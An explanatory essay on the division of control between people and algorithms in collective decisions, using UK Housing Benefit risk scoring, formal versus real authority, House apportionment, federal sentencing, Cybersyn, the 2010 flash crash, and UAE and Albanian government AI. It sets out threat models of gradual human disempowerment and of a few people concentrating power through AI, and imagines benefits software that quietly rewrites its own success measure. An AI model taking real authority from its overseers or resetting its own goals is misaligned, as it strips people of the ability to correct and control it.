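# Human and algorithmic control over collective decisions in the long run

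## Who controls a collective decision: the basic concepts

A collective decision is made by or for a group and binds its members. Examples include a law, a ruling on a benefit claim, and a company's strategy. Governments and firms are passing more of the work behind such decisions to algorithms, some of which follow rules that people wrote, while others learned their rules from data. How the division of control between people and algorithms might change over decades and centuries is an open question, as is whether some division could become practically permanent. People disagree about this partly because nobody can observe the future, and partly because they use "control" to mean several different things, and someone can have control in one sense but not in another.

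### One decision, six stages

Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes in Britain pay their rent, is a convenient example. Local councils run it, and the national Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) oversees them. When a retired tenant's award is up for review, the council decides whether the weekly payment stays the same, rises, falls or stops. Officially, one officer makes that decision, but it has six stages, and each limits the options at later stages.

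Someone first has to set the goal. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) states it as paying the right amount to the right person at the right time, and offers councils about £10.3 million to look for changes of circumstances that claimants have not reported. The measure used for this goal is narrower. According to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, a set of answers to councils from 2021, DWP divides the value of the benefit reductions a council achieved by the value a statistical model predicted from the claimants' age, gender, savings, income, tenancy and household. Increases do not count, DWP explained, because unidentified reductions are far larger in number and value, and a measure covering both would be very complicated. That is reasonable enough, but whoever chose the formula also set much of the goal.

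The next stage is the choice of evidence, which includes both which claims to review and what the officer examines in each. Every month DWP sends each council a file with a risk score for every live claim, which is the estimated probability that the entitlement has changed. The officer asks the tenant for documents, checks them against other data and drafts the options by recalculating the award. She then chooses one. The council carries out the choice by changing the payment and writing to the tenant. It can also stop payments during the process. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* warns claimants that the council will suspend a claim if they do not complete the review within a month. The last stage is the appeal, in which the tenant can ask the council to look again and then go to an independent tribunal.

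In 2026 people do most of this work. DWP does not require councils to follow the order of the scores, and it expects them to review nearly all their standard pension-age claims within the year anyway. The score had a firmer hold at the start. From October 2020 DWP marked out the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country, and Runnymede Borough Council's *Housing Benefit accuracy* told residents that the council picked the highest scorers for review. Even then the score governed who had to fill in the form much more than it governed the award. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that two-thirds of the claims that the system had flagged as potentially high risk over three years were legitimate. (The pilot had suggested roughly the reverse: in it, as Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) recalls, two out of three high-risk cases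 were receiving the wrong amount.)

In a hypothetical arrangement under the same law, software would pick the tenant's claim, fetch her pension and bank records, recalculate the award and write the letter. Every quarter, it would also change its own measure of success to favour whatever had saved the most money the quarter before. The officer would see a finished proposal and an "approve" button, with 150 more proposals waiting. DWP's scheme does not work like this, but if it did, every letter would still go out in the officer's name, and a tribunal would still treat the decision as the council's. The software would have settled the goal, the evidence and the options before the officer opened the file, leaving her to agree or start again from scratch.

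### Formal and real authority

The standard terms for this split come from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. The officer with the button has formal authority but has lost most of his or her real authority.

In their model, this happens without anybody breaking a rule. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike at first. The superior can spend time studying them, and learns what they are worth with probability $E$. The subordinate can do the same, and learns it with probability $e$. If the superior knows what the projects are worth, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate knows, she approves his proposal, because at least one project would be very bad for her and choosing blindly would be worse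 than accepting his favourite. He therefore has real authority with probability $(1-E)e$, even though she could always overrule him. Suppose the benefits officer properly studies one file in twenty and the software always has a proposal ready. Then $E=0.05$, $e=1$, and the software has real authority over 95% of the awards.

How much this costs her depends on a further number. The superior's expected payoff is

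$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E),$$

where $B$ is the value to her of her own favourite project, $g_P(E)$ is the cost of the effort she puts into studying, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of $B$ that she can expect when the subordinate gets his favourite. With $\alpha$ close to 1, rubber-stamping is nearly free. With $\alpha$ close to 0, she signs away almost everything she wanted. In this small setting $\alpha$ stands for what people who work on AI call alignment, the degree to which a system or an institution does what the people it is meant to serve want. Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that push real authority downwards while the superior keeps her formal right, among them overload, urgent decisions and several superiors who share the job of intervening. All of these are familiar in a benefits office.

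The theory of formal and real authority is about human subordinates, and applying it to software needs some care. A program has no career to advance, so when its proposals differ from what the officer would want, the cause is the target somebody gave it or the data it learned from. In the model, a main reason to hand over formal authority is that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder at finding things out. Software does not slacken when someone overrules it, so an organisation has one reason fewer to give it any formal right. Real authority can still move to software while the same people sign every decision, and an organisation chart will not show the change. A decision is under algorithmic control when a rule-following or learned computer system determines it in practice, whoever signs it.

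### Three forms of oversight

Human oversight is people's ability to understand, correct and stop an algorithmic system. People can exercise it by approving each decision before it takes effect, by letting the system run and stepping in on exceptions, or by setting its goals and reviewing its aggregate results.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher borrows a related scale from the debate about military drones and applies it to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, algorithms select people for auditing only when an official asks. With a human on the loop, the system continuously sorts through data and issues recommendations, even court summonses, on its own, and officials choose whether to follow them. With the human out of the loop, the machines do everything. Approving each case puts a person in the loop, and monitoring exceptions puts one on it. Setting goals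 and reviewing totals doesn't fit exactly anywhere on the scale, because nobody watches individual cases but people still set the target and can turn the system off. DWP already supervises its councils in roughly this way. It tracks how many reviews each council completes and what changes they produce, talks regularly with the managers, and may take money back from a council that does not improve. DWP is supervising people, but the method would work the same way on software.

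Each form of control misses some errors. Approving every case can catch one tenant's wrong award, if the officer has time to look. DWP puts the average cost of a full review at £30.13, so its £10.3 million pays for about 340,000 reviews, and an organisation under pressure to save money will be tempted to keep the sign-off but give officers less time for each case. Someone who monitors exceptions sees only the cases that meet a preset definition of exceptional. Checking totals misses individual errors, as well as any type of error the measure leaves out. DWP's measure excludes increases, so a council could score very well on it while overlooking every tenant who was owed more money. Danaher adds that some systems rely on factors too complex for a person to follow, which makes it hard for an official to question their reasoning under any form of control, whether in the loop or on it.

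The three therefore should not be ranked by how close the person is to the case. Managers who never see a file, but who understand the target and can change it, may have more real authority than an officer who approves every file.

### How much algorithms decide, and for whom

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of governance in which computer algorithms collect, organise and process the data used to make public decisions, and so structure and limit how people can take part in those decisions. He intends the term to be neutral and not to imply that machines have seized power, but he argues that such systems threaten the legitimacy of public decisions.

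On that definition an algocracy can be large or small, and it can serve almost anyone. Writers often merge two questions: how much the algorithms decide, and who can change the algorithms' goals or switch them off. Housing Benefit shows that the answers can change independently. When a council reviewed claims in order of their risk scores in 2020, some of the local officer's discretion passed to a model and to the central DWP analysts who had built it and could rebuild it. The tenant had no say over the formula under either arrangement.

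Extreme cases show that how much software decides is different from how much control people have. A dictator with a loyal police force can rule without algorithms. A society could also automate nearly every public decision and let its voters reset the goals at each election. If we judged the two by how much software decides, the second would be more worrying, which seems wrong to most people who care about self-government.

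### What counts as lock-in

A transfer of real authority may last a week or forever. Very long or permanent transfers are usually called lock-in, a term with at least three definitions.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, writes of humanity "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and later authors quote him as calling key aspects of the future "almost impossible to change". This account describes lock-in in terms of what people are able to do. It fits what Ord calls an undesired dystopia, a society whose members all want to escape their situation but cannot coordinate to do it. It fits less well with the desired dystopia, another of his categories listed in *What is Lock-In*, by the research group Formation Research. In a desired dystopia, people mistakenly want the world they have. They could change it but never will, so whether change is "almost impossible" for them depends on what counts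 as an option.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject the definition for about that reason in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.) It becomes hard to say who has which options once somebody has created the entities in charge to disfavour certain changes. They instead define lock-in as an event before which there is notable uncertainty about how some important feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and after which far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. Human extinction counts as lock-in, and so does the moment when independent groups of settlers have left Earth in different directions and nobody can ever coordinate them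 again. They concede that their definition misses a moral difference, because it treats a ruler who rashly fixes his current opinions just like a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind.

The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he would rather not use the term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that "lock-in" suggests a state that is inescapable and unchanging. Some of the central cases involve powerful people who could change course but continue not to. And if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change a great deal over the centuries, yet which country had become dominant could still matter in the long run. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on early events that could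 have gone otherwise. MacAskill calls it persistent if it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably changes how good one should expect the future to be. His term includes events that change the odds of later outcomes without fixing any of them. However, it doesn't distinguish a slight narrowing of the future from a total one, and it excludes permanent features that make the future neither better nor worse.

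The three accounts of lock-in concern much larger cases than Housing Benefit, but applying them to it helps show how they differ. Suppose councils have let go everyone who could assess a claim by hand, but each council can still vote to drop the software. Under Ord's wording, whether this is lock-in depends on whether hiring and training new staff is a real option, which is open to argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would ask what a very well-informed observer would bet on. If no council is ever likely to hold that vote, the arrangement is locked in, even though everyone keeps their formal authority. MacAskill would also ask whether tenants should expect to be better or worse off as a result. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's test is the most usable because it doesn't require settling who could have done otherwise. Under their test, lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes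 remain likely than before.

### Five paths

The two questions, how much algorithms decide and for whom, mark out five broad directions in which control could move.

1. People keep control. Algorithms may do an enormous amount of work, but people hold real authority over the goals and over the choices that matter most, and they can take a task back.
2. A lasting mixture. Software determines some kinds of decision and people determine others, and the boundary wanders without reaching either end.
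3. A willing handover to algorithms that serve people. People knowingly give up real authority, and perhaps formal authority too, to systems that do what they want. A constitution that AGI enforces on behalf of everyone living under it would be an example.
4. A drift in which nobody keeps control. One office after another delegates for its own good reasons, nobody chooses the sum of these choices, and the result answers to no one. Gradual disempowerment is the name for this step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces human work and judgment.
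5. Control by a few people through algorithms. A small group gains what many people used to influence, which is power concentration, and software does the work for which rulers once needed willing officials and soldiers. MacAskill's illustration is a Stalin who staffs the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

The handover, the drift and the rule of a few may all involve the same amount of automation, but they differ in whom the machines serve. An observer might be unable to tell them apart for some years. The handover depends on alignment in a way that the others do not, because a society that willingly hands control to badly aligned systems ends up in the drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote in 2023 that nobody had solved alignment for advanced AI, and that permanent human disempowerment could follow if people kept building more numerous and more capable systems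 without much progress on it.

Any of the five could be reversible or locked in. MacAskill grants that a world dictator might later cede power, but adds that a dictator may well want to entrench it indefinitely. People might also lock in their own control by designing an institution that only a democratic vote could change, though whether such an arrangement could last for millions of years is disputed. Small reversals are common; between 2020 and 2026, for example, control over the order in which councils reviewed Housing Benefit claims passed largely back from a risk score to officers.

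## What happened when earlier decisions were handed to rules and machines

Within six years, the Housing Benefit risk score had much less influence over the order of reviews. Other handovers have lasted far longer. The same formula, for example, has divided US House seats among the states since 1941. US federal criminal sentencing, Chile's state-run factories in the early 1970s, and share trading are useful comparisons because each turned out differently. The factories and share trading depended on computers, while the House formula and the sentencing rules began on paper. But a rule that fixes an outcome in advance takes authority from an official in much the same way whether a clerk or a computer applies it.

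### Seats in the US House of Representatives

The Constitution gives each state House seats according to its population, with a minimum of one. Populations never divide evenly into seats, so someone has to decide how to handle the fractions. Until 1920, Congress did this itself after each ten-year census, choosing both a formula and a size for the House. Karlan notes in *Reapportionment, Nonapportionment, and Recovering Some Lost History of One Person, One Vote* that between 1870 and 1920 Congress always enlarged the House enough that no state lost a seat.

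By 1910 the House had reached 435 members and had no room for more, so every gain for one state now meant a loss for another. After the 1920 census, Congress passed no apportionment. The U.S. Census Bureau explains that rural politicians dominated Congress and stood to lose influence to the growing cities. The 1910 populations governed the distribution of House seats and presidential electors for over twenty years, as Chafee recalled in *Reapportionment of the House of Representatives Under the 1950 Census* (1951).

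An act of 1929 ended the stalemate by letting a new distribution of seats take effect if the U.S. Congress does nothing. Previously, inaction had kept the old distribution in place. Under the version that Congress passed in 1941, the President sends Congress each state's population and the number of seats the formula gives it. The Clerk of the House then has fifteen days to send each governor a certificate. The result stands until the next census or a "subsequent statute".

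The formula in the 1941 act is the method of equal proportions. Every state first gets one seat. The other 385 go out one at a time, each to the state with the highest priority value, which is

$$\frac{P}{\sqrt{n(n+1)}},$$

where $P$ is the state's population and $n$ is the number of seats it already has. (The U.S. Census Bureau's *Computing Apportionment* has $n(n-1)$ under the root, because there $n$ counts the seat that the state would gain. The numbers come out the same.) After the 2020 census the largest value was California's 27,984,993, according to Amstat News' *Demystifying Apportionment Computations for the US House of Representatives*, so California got the 51st seat.

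Suppose a country has seven seats to divide between two states, one with 5.55 million people and the other with 1.45 million. Each state starts with one seat. As the large state goes from one seat to five, its priority values are 3.92, 2.27, 1.60, 1.24 and 1.013 million. The small state's value while it holds one seat is 1.025 million. The large state therefore wins the next four seats and narrowly loses the last one, so it ends with five seats and the small state with two.

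Daniel Webster's method, which Congress has also used, replaces the square root with $n+\tfrac12$. The large state's claim to a sixth seat becomes $5.55/5.5 = 1.009$ million and the small state's claim to a second becomes $1.45/1.5 = 0.967$ million, so the large state gets six seats and the small state gets one.

Arithmetic alone can't determine which allocation is fairer. Under equal proportions, which gives the states 5 and 2 seats, the average districts have 1.11 million and 725,000 people, so the larger exceeds the smaller by 53%. Under Webster's method, which gives them 6 and 1, the gap is 57%, so equal proportions does better on this measure. But Webster's method does better on representatives per million residents, where the two states differ by 0.39, compared with 0.48 under equal proportions. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *The House of Representatives Apportionment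 Formula* finds that each of the usual methods is the most equitable by at least one test, and describes the choice among the tests as arguably a matter of judgment. As with DWP's measure for Housing Benefit, much of the decision is made in choosing the formula.

Members of Congress knew in 1941 how the choice of method would affect each state's seats, because President Franklin Roosevelt had sent them the results under both methods that January in his *Transmittal to Congress of Census Figures for Reapportionment* (1941). The 1929 act would have applied Webster's method, then known as major fractions, by default. Congress switched to equal proportions, which moved one seat from Republican-leaning Michigan to Democratic Arkansas. The House passed the bill by 210 votes to 142, according to Voteview's *77th Congress > House > Vote 11*. The U.S. Supreme Court later remarked that the vote followed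 party lines, except that Michigan's Democrats opposed the bill, and that partisan concerns may have influenced the choice. The majority thus replaced the automatic rule the first time it would have produced a seat they didn't want, and the replacement has stayed in place for 85 years.

The most serious challenge came from Montana, which lost one of its two seats after the 1990 census. Its claim to a second seat ranked 441st on the priority list for 435 seats. That left 803,655 people in a single district, against a national average of 572,466. Montana pointed out that another formula, Dean's method, would have moved one seat from Washington State to Montana and changed nothing for the other 48 states. In 1991 a panel of three federal judges agreed and struck down the 1941 act.

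The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in March 1992. Moving the seat would have cut the two states' combined deviation from the ideal district from 260,550 people to 209,165, but it would have increased the relative deviation in both states, from 40.4% to 42.5% in Montana and from 5.4% to 6.7% in Washington. The justices found nothing in mathematics or the Constitution that says which measure should count, and so left the choice to Congress. (Under the same formula, Montana regained its second seat after the 2020 census.)

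Montana had also objected to the automation itself, arguing that members of Congress should vote on each apportionment. The Court found no merit in this objection. It thought a set procedure that avoids partisan quarrels makes the result more legitimate, provided that the rule stays "open to challenge or change at any time". Congress can still legally change the method. It did so four times between 1842 and 1941 but has not done so since. Karlan calls the process a "machine that would go of itself", an old phrase for the Constitution.

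People still fight over the population figures that go into the apportionment formula. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed leaving undocumented and temporary immigrants out of those figures, without changing the formula itself. Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026) cites a 2020 Pew Research Center estimate that excluding undocumented immigrants alone might have taken one seat each from California, Florida and Texas and given them to Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio. That is three times as many seats as the change of formula moved in 1941, so someone who wants a different House without a vote in Congress has more to gain from changing who counts as a resident than from changing the formula. Education Week's *Changes to Census Could Affect School Funding, Programs* (2026) reports that the rule was still pending in November, after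 150,000 public comments.

### Federal sentencing

In 1984 Congress set up the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write sentencing guidelines for the federal courts, and the first manual took effect in 1987. The manual gives each crime an offence level, which rises or falls with facts such as the amount of money stolen. A table then combines that level with the defendant's criminal record to give a range in months. A first offender at level 20 faces 33 to 41 months. The judge still ran the hearing and signed the sentence, but had to stay inside the range unless the case fitted one of a limited set of grounds for departing from it. Congress, but generally not the judge, could change this arrangement at any time.

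In *United States v. Booker*, decided on 12 January 2005, the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines "advisory instead of mandatory", in the words of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Preliminary Quarterly Data Report*. Judges had been finding facts that raised the binding range, so defendants could get longer sentences because of facts no jury had found, which violated their right to a jury. The Court struck out the clause that made the range binding and a related clause that set the standard for reviewing sentences on appeal, but left the rest of the 1984 sentencing law in place. Judges must still calculate the range before they decide whether to follow it.

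Since then a judge has been able to impose a "variance", a sentence outside the range that rests on the general aims of sentencing law instead of an exception in the manual. The U.S. Sentencing Commission publishes yearly shares:

| Fiscal year | Within the range | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 48.6% | 25.5% |
| 2019 | 51.4% | 25.0% |
| 2022 | 41.9% | 32.2% |
| 2025 | 51.5% | 31.2% |

The remaining sentences are departures that the manual allows, such as a reduction for helping prosecutors. About half of federal sentences therefore still fall within the guidelines' range, two decades after the guidelines stopped being mandatory.

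The share of sentences within the guideline range is a poor measure of how much authority the guidelines have kept. A judge who sentences within the range may have deferred to it or may simply agree with it. A variance doesn't always show a judge resisting, either. The U.S. Sentencing Commission keeps a separate category for sentences below the range that the prosecution initiated, proposed or accepted. The share within the range also rose by almost ten percentage points between 2022 and 2025, although the guidelines were advisory throughout. A different mix of cases could explain that as easily as a change in judges' attitudes. Measuring the guidelines' influence would require knowing what sentences the same judges would have given without a range.

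The federal sentencing manual appears to influence judges considerably. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) calls it the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence, and 61,678 defendants received sentences under it in fiscal year 2024. Judges have also influenced the manual. Courts had been using variances more and the manual's own departures less, according to the National Law Review. The Sentencing Commission could not make judges use the separate step for considering departures, so it dropped that step in November 2025.

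Judges regained their formal authority in a day, but in practice they recovered only part of their power. It may matter that other judges restored that formal authority.

### Project Cybersyn

Chile's experiment is much more famous as a case of machines running a society, though it fits that description much less well. President Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising industry quickly and needed a way to manage it. In 1971 it brought in the British management theorist Stafford Beer, who worked with a Chilean team on a system called Project Cybersyn. The aim was to regulate the growing state-owned sector and manage the economy's passage to socialism, according to the abstract of a 2006 article by the historian Eden Medina, as given in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Socialist Cybernetics in Allende's Chile*.

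The computing was modest. Factories sent figures by telex, a network of typewriters connected by wire, and staff put them on punch cards and fed them to a single IBM 360 mainframe, as 421 recounts from Medina's book. Software called Cyberstride checked the figures for signs of trouble, but it did not set output, move workers or choose suppliers. When a warning came, managers and central officials had to "scramble to find solutions", such as another source of supplies, according to *Project Cybersyn*, a scholar's notes on the book. Trained engineers had gone to each plant to work out which variables the software should watch. In the project's best-known part, a futuristic operations room with seven armchairs, people used buttons in the armrests to switch between more than 1,500 projected slides.

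In the terms used for Housing Benefit, Cyberstride took over part of the choice of evidence and left the later steps to people. Anyone who received a warning could ignore it. A plant was supposed to get some time to fix a problem itself before anyone higher up heard of it. But the same notes say that in practice the staff told the plant, the central telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo. The plants lost some of their promised autonomy mainly because people at the centre wanted to know about problems, not because of the software.

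Cybersyn ended on 11 September 1973, when a coup overthrew the Allende government that had ordered it (Medina, *Project Cybersyn*). Nobody had tried the system, found that it governed badly and taken the decisions back, so the coup is not evidence against the software. Chile had never finished building it, according to MIT's page on Medina's book, and two years was too short a time to learn whether managers would have come to rely on its warnings.

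### Share trading and the crash of 6 May 2010

In share trading, people handed individual decisions to machines but kept control over the limits. Share trading is an imperfect match for the other cases because each trade is a private decision. But a market price affects everyone who holds the share, and the rules for stopping a market are fully collective decisions.

On 6 May 2010 a fund wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, to protect shares it already owned. It could have sold them as one block, hired a broker or had a trader manage the sale. Instead, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports, the fund used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. That rule is cautious in a calm market, but when prices fall, frightened and automated traders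 can push up the volume, which makes the program sell faster. A person told to sell at the same rate would probably have checked the price at some point.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs what followed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the sequence. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the program sold about 35,000 contracts into a market that was running out of buyers. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange, Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and prices began to recover. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

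The exchange had decided in advance when trading should stop, and a computer stopped it. The pause lasted five seconds, too short for anyone to convene a meeting or even read the news. Drum (2010) was uneasy for this reason, observing that the events no longer happened "at human speeds". Individual shares had a separate crisis that afternoon, with a few trades at a penny, and people at the exchanges had to cancel the most extreme trades afterwards.

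Regulators reacted by adding more limits of the same kind. From June 2010, if a large company's share price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in that share stopped across the country for five minutes. In 2013 regulators began replacing these pauses with price bands, which block trades too far from the recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Regulators also lowered the threshold for the first market-wide halt from a one-day fall of 10% to one of 7%. The market did not fall far enough on 6 May 2010 to reach the old threshold. The new threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

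None of these rules returned buying or selling decisions to people. They belong to the third form of oversight, in which people set the terms and review the results. Regulators and exchanges can change the thresholds and have done so, but it is much less clear whether they understand the programs that trade within those limits.

### Why some handovers lasted

Somebody had the right to overrule the rule or machine in all four cases, so that right doesn't distinguish the cases that lasted from the others. Congress can replace the House formula by passing a law, and it could have made the sentencing guidelines advisory itself. Chilean ministers could have unplugged the telex machines. Exchanges can change the rules for their trading halts.

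The House formula and the sentencing guidelines differed in how often somebody had both the power and a reason to challenge them. The House formula produces one set of results every ten years, and a rival formula would change very few of them. In 1990 Dean's method would have given Montana a seat, taken one from Washington and left every other state's total unchanged. The sentencing guidelines affected tens of thousands of defendants a year. Many of them stood to gain years of freedom from a successful challenge, and the courts had to hear them, so a flaw in the guidelines was far more likely to be challenged. On this account, the House formula has lasted partly because, once a formula is in place, little depends on which one it is. That makes its persistence less alarming than the word "machine" suggests.

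The apportionment formula also survives because it is the default. Before 1929, the old distribution of seats stayed in place when Congress deadlocked. Since then, the formula has taken effect even when Congress is indifferent or cannot agree. Cybersyn had no such default, so it depended on continuing government support.

Reversal was also easier where people had kept doing the work. Federal judges went on hearing evidence and passing sentence under the binding guidelines, so they already had the knowledge, staff and courtrooms to decide for themselves after *Booker*. Reversal would be harder for traders, because a firm that went back to executing its orders by hand would be at a disadvantage against faster machines in every trade. Regulators could slow all firms down together, and trading halts do so for a few minutes at a time, but regulators have not tried to return ordinary trading to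 people.

When people did push back, they usually took back only part of the decision. The Supreme Court kept the guidelines as the starting point for every sentence. Regulators limited automated trading. In 1941 Congress replaced one automatic formula with another. Only Chile's system ended completely, and soldiers ended it for their own reasons. If there is a pattern, it favours a lasting mixture of human and algorithmic control, with a shifting boundary, over complete control by either.

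These four cases are weak evidence, though. They are well known because they are striking, and they aren't a random sample of the decisions that governments and markets have handed to rules. Officials must have dropped many formulas without historians noticing, and other formulas may be so settled that no one thinks of them as handovers. A representative sample could contain far more reversals than these four suggest, or far fewer. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Trading is fast, private, competitive and international, and the House formula is none of these, so one can't tell which difference kept people from taking trading back.

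A larger obstacle to predicting the future from these systems is that all of them needed people to keep them going. Census workers count the population, engineers chose Chile's variables, and programmers and exchange staff maintain the trading systems. These people can refuse, go on strike or point out that something has gone wrong, and a ruler or legislature that wants a system stopped can order them to stop. None of the four systems could change its own goal, whereas the software in the imaginary benefits office does so every quarter. Even the House formula, the closest of them to a machine that runs itself, depends on the Clerk of the House to send the letters. Under the 1941 act, if there is no Clerk or the Clerk cannot act, the duty passes to the Sergeant at Arms, and then to the Doorkeeper.

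## Algorithms that governments use now

Choosing cases less selectively would mean starting from a full list of the systems that governments run and following each one to see whether people took back control. Nobody has such a list. The United States and Britain come closest, with official registers, both of which have grown quickly.

### What the registers count

Federal agencies in the United States report their uses of AI every year to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a 105% increase from 1,757 entries in 2024, but this probably overstates the growth. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), a fuller version of the 2024 list, has 2,133 entries, which makes the increase 69%, the figure in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption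 across the federal government*. Many of the 2025 entries are only plans. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Britain's register is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish a record for each tool. It covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a minister's parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). In May 2025 it held 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By spring 2026 it held 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a page on the OECD's AI site. Tesseract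 Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an unofficial count from summer 2026, lists 136 records from 73 bodies. Much of this growth must be in record-keeping rather than in the use of algorithms, because the standard became mandatory for central government only in 2024 and many of the tools are older than their records.

Both registers have large gaps. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and lets agencies report ordinary commercial software in consolidated form. Agencies write their own entries, and Brookings notes that some offices are unsure what to report. The US register also leaves out anything done through DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. In Britain, publishing records is voluntary for bodies outside central government. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording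 Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also allows exemptions where a record could harm law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, or help people game the system.

Even a complete register wouldn't show how much authority has moved from officials to programs. A program that summarises emails and one that ranks benefit claims for investigation each count as one entry. Agencies classed 351 of the 2,133 uses in the 2024 inventory, about one in six, as affecting people's rights or safety, but that label doesn't show whether officials overrule the program. Some of the most harmful systems of the past decade might not count as AI. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly billed hundreds of thousands of people, relied on dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

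### The United Arab Emirates' plan for AI agents

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move half of the government's sectors and services to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. This may be the most sweeping transfer of government work to software so far. An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, such as checking a document, updating a record and issuing a licence. The government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the technology, which gives them a reason to spend less time studying what the software proposes. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this is how superiors lose real authority.

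Progress since then has been slower than the announcement suggests. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop that opened the project's strategic track, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). By late October the federal government had announced agents for procurement, tax auditing, "customer happiness" and technical support. But individual emirates run most of the working services listed in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a survey by the state news agency, WAM. Abu Dhabi's service platform automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments. Ajman announced in July that it had used an agent to renew a trade licence, the first such government transaction in the country. The federal entries are mainly staff training, a design guide and a laboratory for testing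 agents, which opened on 22 October.

The 50% target is also hard to interpret. Dubai's electricity and water authority says it has turned 16 of its 21 services into "AI-enhanced, autonomous services". Thirteen of the 16 count because a payment reconciliation framework supports them. A government that counts this way could reach 50% without letting software decide anything that people are likely to dispute.

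In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, describes limits on the government's use of AI. Officials mapped every government service and judged that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. The government isn't considering AI for the other 30% for now, because a mistake there would do too much harm. Al Olama called any decision by an AI agent that affects a person's livelihood "a red line". Every AI agent in the federal government must also connect to a "control tower" that logs what it does, and both people and AI systems audit the logs.

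This is oversight by monitoring, so much depends on whether the auditors can step in before a decision takes effect. The red line would be a stronger safeguard, if the government keeps to it. But tax auditing is already among the first uses, and a tax bill can easily affect someone's livelihood. An agent that only suggests which companies to audit might not cross the line, but one that sets the bill would.

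In November the Cabinet approved a full strategy, which aims for half of government operations, services and procedures to use models "supported by Agentic AI" (WAM, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). This may only be a change of wording, but adding AI support to a service is much easier than letting AI make the decisions. Two days later, *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported that 17 partners had joined the programme and listed its targets for training, speed and accuracy, but gave no figure for the share of government work converted so far.

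### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual minister with a female avatar. He said that it would gradually take over decisions about procurement, the government's buying of goods and services from private firms, and that this would remove the opportunity for bribes, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. The European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about corruption in Albania's procurement. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. As a minister it has no building, staff or budget.

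A year later Diella still had no clear role in awarding contracts. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had barely finished drafting its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that developed and runs Diella, in a case about rigged tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that Diella's own development was not among those tenders. The charges remain unproven, but they point to a weakness in Rama's argument. If software chose the winning bids, people would have a reason to bribe whoever controlled the software.

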